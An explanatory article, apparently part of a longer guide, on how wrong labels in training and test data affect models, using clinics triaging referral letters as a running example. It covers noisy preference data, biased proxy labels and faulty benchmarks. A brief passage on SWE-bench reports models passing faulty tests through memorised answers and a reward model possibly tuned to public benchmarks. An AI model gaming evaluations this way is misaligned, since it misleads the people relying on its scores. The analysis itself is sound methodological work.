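The misread rule produces far fewer wrong labels, but the model is wrong about all of these patients, and collecting more letters reinforces the mistake. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the same distinction in statistics between random error, which makes measurements less reliable, and systematic error, which can bias conclusions even in large samples.

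Random noise does more harm to rare cases, because a small group is more likely to end up with mostly wrong labels by chance. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a disease with 15 letters in the training set will have most of them mislabelled 0.4% of the time, compared with 10% for a disease with three letters.

Noise can also be random within each class but more common in one of them. Suppose annotators overlook 40% of urgent letters and never raise a false alarm. In a group of similar letters of which 70% are urgent, only 42% get the label "urgent", so the model marks the whole group "not urgent". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that moving the cut-off corrects this:

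cut-off = (1 − share of urgent letters mislabelled + share of other letters mislabelled) / 2

Here the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the model marks the group urgent again. The clinics would first have to estimate the two error rates, for example from letters with gold-standard labels.

### How many more examples random noise requires

Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ, whatever the letter says. If a share p of a group of similar letters is urgent, the share with the label "urgent" is:

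0.5 + (1 − 2ρ) × (p − 0.5)

Flipping a fraction ρ of binary labels at random pulls every group towards an even split. When ρ is 20%, each group keeps 60% of its original distance from an even split. The majority label stays the same as long as ρ is below 50%, but its smaller lead takes more examples to detect, just as a close election needs a larger poll.

Natarajan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a model trained with a corrected loss:

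corrected loss = ((1 − ρ) × loss for the given label − ρ × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ρ)

If a model gives an urgent letter a 0.9 probability of being urgent, its loss with the right label is 0.11. When 20% of labels are wrong (ρ = 0.2), the corrected loss is −0.63 if this letter's label is right and 3.03 if it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, or about 0.11 again. On average, training therefore pushes the model in the same direction as clean labels would.

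But the individual values vary more widely, which makes the average harder to estimate. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, the main term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). For the linear models they analyse, that term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples.

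| Share of labels flipped | Growth of the main term | Examples needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 1.67 times | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times as many |
| 50% | No limit | No number is enough |

By this measure, 8,000 letters with 20% of their labels randomly wrong are worth about 2,900 correctly labelled letters. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a real model may lose much less. In one test on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

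### Networks can memorise random labels

A large neural network may have enough weights to memorise each label separately, so it need not output 0.20 for all 100 letters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but scored 86% on the test images.

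When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised. The networks learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorised the random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) continues the discussion of why networks that can fit anything still do well on natural data.

If the clinics train a large network for too long, it may memorise the 20 mislabelled letters and mark similar new letters as urgent. Earlier experiments with artificial errors suggest that networks fit the correctly labelled examples first and memorise the mislabelled ones later, so stopping early helps. Many noise-tolerant methods use this effect by giving more weight to examples that the network fits easily.

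### Human errors are harder than artificial ones

Most experiments on label noise flip labels by a simple formula so that researchers know exactly which labels are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) instead paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. They trained the same network on the workers' labels and on artificial labels that mixed up each pair of classes as often as the workers did. The accuracies for artificial errors below are the accuracies for human errors plus the published gaps.

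| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With 17% of the labels wrong, artificial errors lowered accuracy by about two points and human errors by about eight. The artificial errors fell on any image in a class, while the workers' errors were concentrated on confusing images, so a network could learn those errors as if they followed a rule. In a second dataset, with 100 classes and 40% of the labels wrong, the difference in accuracy between human and artificial errors was only 1.2 points. Some of the labels counted as errors there were defensible, such as "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish.

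Label errors that follow a pattern can substantially reduce a model's accuracy, even when the errors are artificial. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites work by Oyen and colleagues in which 20% label noise that tended to turn one class into another lowered test accuracy by up to about 20%.

Wei and colleagues also compared noise-tolerant methods on the human labels. With one worker's labels, a method that corrects the loss using the confusion rates between classes, much as Natarajan and colleagues do for two classes, raised accuracy only from 85.0% to 86.9%. DivideMix reached 95.2%, just 0.2 percentage points below its accuracy on the original labels. It trains two networks, separates out the examples with doubtful labels and still learns from their images. Part of its lead over ordinary training comes from techniques that also help when the labels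 are clean.

### Noisy preference data

Chatbot developers have a strong interest in the effect of wrong labels because they train on preference judgements. Estimates of how many of these labels are wrong vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise at 5–20%, while *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20–40%.

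Wang and colleagues flipped some labels in two preference datasets, then trained small chatbots on them with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-5 compared each chatbot's answers from before and after this training. On conversation data, the trained version of one chatbot won 85.4% of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. With a loss designed to tolerate noise, it won 90.8%, 90.4% and 85.6% at the same three noise levels. The original data already contained errors, which may be why the new loss helped even without added flips.

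The new loss gives little weight to pairs that contradict everything else the model has learned. Ordinary DPO gives those pairs the most weight, and many of them are mislabelled. If the model scores the "better" answer 4 points below the other, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The new loss, set for 20% noise, gives it 0.05. The team doesn't need to know the exact error rate, because in theory a setting that is too high still leads to the right result. But the proof requires that every kind of pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than not, which the clinics' misread rule about chest pain would violate.

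Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with patterned ones. They trained a small model on conversation data and measured how often it preferred the right answer in test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. In one set of runs they flipped the labels on randomly chosen pairs. In the other they chose pairs by answer length, so that shorter answers seemed better.

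| Pairs flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 20% of the labels at random hardly affected DPO or Dr.DPO. Flipping the same number by length brought DPO close to random guessing and Dr.DPO slightly below it, probably because once a model has learned to prefer short answers, the correct pairs look like noise, and a method that discounts noise discounts them too. Cho and colleagues' own method did better with 20% flipped, scoring 58.3%, but it also fell, to 52.0%, with 40% flipped. DPO scored higher with 20% flipped than with 10%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

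Some patterns of error are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a model trained on systematically shifted ratings did almost as well on clean data as one trained on the original ratings, because it could adjust the boundaries between ratings. Random errors did more damage because they destroyed the order of the ratings. Similarly, if the clinics' annotators rated urgency from 1 to 5 and put every letter one point too high, sorting the letters by rating would still work. But if they did so only for letters from one practice, those letters would rank above equally urgent ones from other practices.

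Real errors in a large preference dataset can behave like random noise. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched 160,800 pairs for contradictions and used a language model to judge them, which found 3,873 flawed records. A 9-billion-weight model trained on all the data agreed with the recorded label on only 41% of these, compared with 71% of clean pairs, because the other examples had outweighed the wrong labels. Repairing or removing the flawed records and retraining raised accuracy on the full test set only from 68.5% to 69.0%. No person checked the language model's judgements, so some of the records it judged flawed may be correct.

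### Predicting the wrong thing

A label can be recorded accurately and still be systematically wrong for its purpose. One example is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

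According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. A test against recorded costs would therefore have found nothing wrong, and training on millions more patients would have made the program reproduce the same spending gap more precisely.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label. Combining predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

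Choosing a better label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The choice of features also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it for the same program. A feature such as past spending may improve predictions of cost but make them reflect need less well.

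The clinics would face the same problem if they trained on waiting times. Suppose equally ill patients wait ten days if they live near the hospital and twenty if they live far away. A model that predicts waiting times accurately would rank the distant patients lower. The clinics could check for this by having a doctor label a few hundred letters directly and comparing the model's marks for near and distant patients.

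### Failures that an average hides

Labels can also be correct but too coarse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The label "pneumothorax" covered patients with and without drains, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

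The model's *AUC* is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone noticing the condition.

A radiologist discovered this by reading the cases that the model had missed and noticing that many had no drain. The radiologist then recorded for each pneumothorax in the test set whether a drain was visible, which left the much larger training set untouched. The clinics could do the same with their 200 urgent test letters, of which the model found 150. If missed letters seldom contain the word "urgent", a breakdown might look like this:

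| Urgent test letters | Number | Found by the model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrote "urgent" | 80 | 78 | 98% |
| Doctor did not | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The model adds little for the first group, because staff could find those letters by searching for the word. The important figure is its recall on the second group.

Reading missed cases works only if the reader spots a pattern, so a team can also list the important subgroups in advance and check the model on each one. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures, they found that a model caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. In a set of bone X-rays, they linked one failure to bad labels. Only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", and the model's AUC for these images was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall.

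Software can also search for subgroups by clustering examples that the model represents similarly and comparing error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On the bone X-rays, the clusters hardly differed. One reason such a search can fail, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training teaches networks to ignore differences such as how an image was taken, so clusters based on what the network has learned may not show them. Some training methods protect the worst-off group, but as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, they usually require knowing which group each example belongs to, and that information is often missing.

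### Choosing a remedy

The usual remedies for wrong labels work very differently when 20% of the clinics' labels are wrong at random than when every letter about treated chest pain has the wrong label.

| Remedy | Random errors | Misread rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels per letter | Error rate falls from 20% to about 10% | No change, because all three annotators misread the rule |
| Three times as many letters | Roughly makes up for the noise | No change, and the model becomes more certain |
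| Noise-tolerant training | Often recovers much of the loss | No help, and possibly some harm |
| Corrected guideline | Little help with slips | Removes the cause, once annotators have relabelled the affected letters |

When labelling errors are random and the clinics have enough letters, labelling new letters is more useful than labelling the same ones again. Reading 8,000 letters three times takes 800 hours, as does reading 24,000 letters once. Under the guarantee for random noise, the three readings are worth about 5,000 clean letters and the single reading about 8,600. The clinics have only 10,000 letters, though, so they would have to spend the remaining hours on repeated labels. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote halved the share of wrong labels but raised accuracy only from about 85.5% to 87.8%, probably because the workers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult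 images.

Noise-tolerant training takes no annotator time, so it is worth trying on any large set of labels from crowd workers. However, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that these methods often assume that labels flip at random or at a fixed rate per class, because researchers still understand little about how real annotation errors arise. Real errors may not follow either pattern, so the clinics should test the trained model on letters that doctors have labelled and score each important subgroup separately.

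To fix a systematic error, the clinics have to correct the guideline or choose a different label. This can take little work. If 400 of the letters labelled "urgent" mention chest pain, rereading them takes about 13 hours. The clinics also have to tell the annotators about the correction. A quality expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said the annotation process for driving data lacked this step, so teams could not adjust while they worked and repeated their mistakes.

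## What wrong test labels do to a model's score

The clinics' annotators labelled the test letters as well as the training letters, so the test labels contain errors too. Unlike errors in the training labels, which can change the model, these errors change only its score, and they can make the worse of two models look like the better one.

### The arithmetic on 1,000 letters

Suppose the clinics test two models on 1,000 letters, 60 of which have the wrong label. Model A gives the true label for 95% of the letters, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. Model B gives the true label for 93%. It was trained on labels with the same kinds of error, and it repeats the wrong label on 30 of the 60 mislabelled letters.

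| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, out of 1,000 | 950 | 930 |
| Matches the label on the 940 correctly labelled letters | 893 | 900 |
| Matches the label on the 60 mislabelled letters | 3 | 30 |
| Score | 89.6% | 93.0% |

Model A is right on 95% of the 940 correctly labelled letters, which is 893. On the 60 mislabelled letters, its 57 right answers are marked wrong and its 3 wrong answers are marked right, so it scores 896 out of 1,000, or 89.6%. Model B makes 70 mistakes, but 30 of them match wrong labels and are marked right. The other 40 are on correctly labelled letters, so it scores 930, or 93.0%. Model B therefore ranks first by 3.4 percentage points, although its true accuracy is 2 points lower.

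With two possible answers, the whole effect fits in one formula, counted in letters:

score = truly right − wrong labels + 2 × wrong labels the model repeats

For A this gives 950 − 60 + 2 × 3 = 896, and for B it gives 930 − 60 + 2 × 30 = 930. Subtracting 60 lowers both scores equally, so only the number of wrong labels each model repeats can change the ranking. B would overtake A by repeating 14 of them, and it would repeat about four by chance.

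Wrong labels distort recall more when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters are truly urgent, but 20 of them are labelled "not urgent" and 40 other letters are labelled "urgent". A perfect model marks only the 100 truly urgent letters as urgent and scores 94% for accuracy. But the test set has 120 letters labelled "urgent", and the model marked only 80 of them, so its measured recall is 67%.

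### Why the errors matter more near the top

As a model improves, its real mistakes become fewer but the wrong labels remain. This table assumes the same 60 wrong labels, and models whose mistakes are independent of them:

| Model truly right on | Score | Letters marked as mistakes | Letters where the model was right and the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.6% | 324 | 42 (13%) |
| 90% | 85.2% | 148 | 54 (36%) |
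| 95% | 89.6% | 104 | 57 (55%) |
| 99% | 93.1% | 69 | 59 (86%) |

Even a perfect model would score only 94%, because 6% of the test labels are wrong. If a team reads the apparent mistakes of a model that is right on 95% of the letters to decide what to improve, it will spend more than half its time on letters the model got right.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found this pattern in 66 image models tested on ImageNet. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, an early and weak network, and 42% of those made by the most accurate model.

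Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a similar effect in code. Six language models reviewed short programs, explaining and fixing any fault they found. They wrongly rejected 20.3% of the correct programs when scored against the published labels, and 5.9% when scored against labels that Farrag had checked. The figures cover somewhat different sets of programs, but bad labels probably explain most of the gap. Some of the published tests defined their checks but never ran them. One group of 533 program pairs came from only 91 tasks, so a single wrong label could count against a model several times.

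### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets in 2021 and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). It was at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. These figures are minimums, because people checked only the labels a program had flagged.

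They then compared 34 image models on ImageNet. Removing the errors left the ranking largely unchanged. But on just the mislabelled images for which people had agreed on a better label, switching to the corrected labels nearly reversed the order. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned more of the annotators' error patterns, as Model B did.

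To find out when this would change the choice of model, the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images by discarding correctly labelled ones at random. They scored all the models against the corrected labels. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 at the original share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 overtook it at about 9%. On CIFAR-10, a small network overtook a larger one when the share rose by about five percentage points.

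The small model's advantage may be partly an artefact of how the label errors were found. The program that flagged suspect ImageNet labels used a ResNet-50, so it picked images for which that network predicted a different class from the label. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels, and this selection probably helped the smaller ResNet too. Errors found another way might favour small models less.

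Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, is a clearer recent example of a model like Model B. It agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong in several language-model benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It also ranked high on one benchmark's leaderboard. Its training data may have overlapped with the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, and it's impossible to tell which from its answers alone. Wrong labels also spread, because researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, copied unchanged into later tests.

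### Hard tests collect wrong labels

When models get nearly everything right, researchers often build a harder test from the examples that models still get wrong, which concentrates the label errors. If the clinics built one from the 104 letters that Model A appears to get wrong, 57 of its labels would be wrong.

Guo measured how wrong labels affect models' scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have since relabelled. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, as were 61% of those on the 1,892 images that all 66 models got wrong.

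ImageNet-Hard is a published test made of images that one model failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo re-scored 103 models on it with corrected answers. The best model's score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%, and for each of the five best models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. For about half of the images, the flags came from human relabelling. The rest were flagged only if two AI models both classified the label as wrong, and in a check against one person's labels, 84% of these flags were correct.

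The 13-point rise overstates the change, because Guo added the corrected answers but still accepted the original ones, even when they were wrong. On the images people had relabelled, this lenient scoring raised the best model's score by 8.0 points. When only objects that people had found in the picture counted as correct, the gain was 1.0 point, because the model also lost credit for naming objects that weren't there.

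Human review after selection may prevent the problem. ImageNet-A was also built from images that a model misclassified, but people then picked out the clear ones. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample from ImageNet-A, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects, chosen partly because the leading models of the time failed them. Scale Labs describes a check that removed questions a model could answer by searching the web, but this check doesn't find wrong answers in the answer key.

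For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every question and answer, and had AI models attempt each question eight times as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside the other 689 as uncertain, for example because experts disagreed. They also cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

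Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the exam. Some of the gain may come from how the exam was revised, because models' answers helped to find and repair the faulty questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

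The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses HLE-Diamond in its current index and lists the original among its legacy evaluations.

### Faulty tests of coding

In a coding benchmark, automatic tests serve as the labels. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and three engineers reviewed each one before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the problem never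 mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't ask for.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Models could also pass faulty tests if they had memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software that had the feature missing from the description. Model B's advantage could also arise this way, since a model that has memorised the faulty key scores higher than one that only solves the problem.

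OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. Weak tests raise scores, which helps explain how models reached 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was less likely to find weak tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

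### A preference test that penalises the better answer

Song and colleagues audited the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. A program flagged about 450 of the 8,535 usable pairs, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 of these as label errors. Three models already trained to be helpful and harmless disagreed with the human label on 73–83% of the 191 pairs, compared with about 37% of all pairs. A model's score falls when it prefers what is probably the better answer in a mislabelled pair.

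No person checked the 191 errors, and models trained in similar ways may simply share Gemini's preferences. Two other language models also reviewed the pairs. At least two of the three reviewers agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. On those 38, the trained models disagreed with the human label 87–95% of the time. The test set probably contains more than 191 errors, because Gemini found fault with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. At that rate, the whole set would contain well over a thousand.

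### When the ranking changes and when it doesn't

Correcting labels changed rankings most in tests of *text-to-SQL*, the task of turning an English question into a database query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the examples in one popular test set and in 62.8% of the examples they could check in another. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten.

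They corrected 100 examples from the first benchmark and re-scored 16 systems. Some systems rose or fell by as many as nine places. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the 100 examples before correction had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set (1 would mean the same order), but only 0.32 with the ranking after correction. Each example counts for one percentage point, so some of the smaller moves may be due to chance.

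In other studies, correcting the test labels barely changed how models ranked. In the 2021 audit, the ranking of 34 image models stayed largely the same. On ImageNet-Hard, where more than a third of the labels were wrong, no model in Guo's top ten moved more than one place under lenient scoring. Song and colleagues trained four versions of a chatbot on differently cleaned data, and their ranking stayed the same after the researchers repaired the test set.

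The formula for the clinics' letters explains both results. However many labels are wrong, the models' ranking stays the same if the errors lower every model's score by the same number of points. The ranking changes when some models repeat many more wrong labels than others and the true gaps between models are small. Text-to-SQL developers check their systems against the same public examples during development, so some systems may have picked up more of the annotators' habits than others.

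Wrong labels can't reverse one model's lead over another if the lead is more than twice the error rate. With 6% of labels wrong, a model that leads by more than 12 points would still be ahead if the labels were corrected. Most leads between good models are much smaller, and at the error rates Jin and Zhu found, this rule can't guarantee any lead.

The scores can be inaccurate even when the ranking is unchanged. The clinics want to know how many urgent letters their model will miss, as well as whether it beats another model.

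### What a team should do with its own test set

The clinics should have doctors label the test set, because a model trained on the annotators' labels may have learned their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues recommend spending on test labels even if that means lower-quality training labels. Two doctors could separately label all 2,000 test letters in about 133 hours, following the guideline but without seeing the annotators' labels or the model's answers. A third doctor would settle their disagreements. If some letters remain in dispute, the clinics can report the score twice, first counting the model's answers on those letters as all right and then as all wrong.

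The clinics should then estimate how many wrong labels remain and publish that figure with the score. In 10 hours, another doctor could relabel 300 test letters chosen at random, not from the model's apparent mistakes. If 9 of the 300 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%.

If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a model that scores 92.5% has a true accuracy between 89.5% and 95.5% on the letters. The true accuracy is about 95.2% if the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, and 89.5% if the model repeats every wrong label. Recall is also uncertain because the test set has only 200 urgent letters. Even if every label is correct, a recall of 75% has a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%.

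If the clinics only need to choose between two models, a doctor can read just the letters on which the models disagree, because both models score the same on the rest. Models A and B make 50 and 70 mistakes, so they disagree on at most 120 of the 1,000 letters. Reading those takes at most four hours instead of 33, and would show that Model A is right on 20 more letters than Model B.
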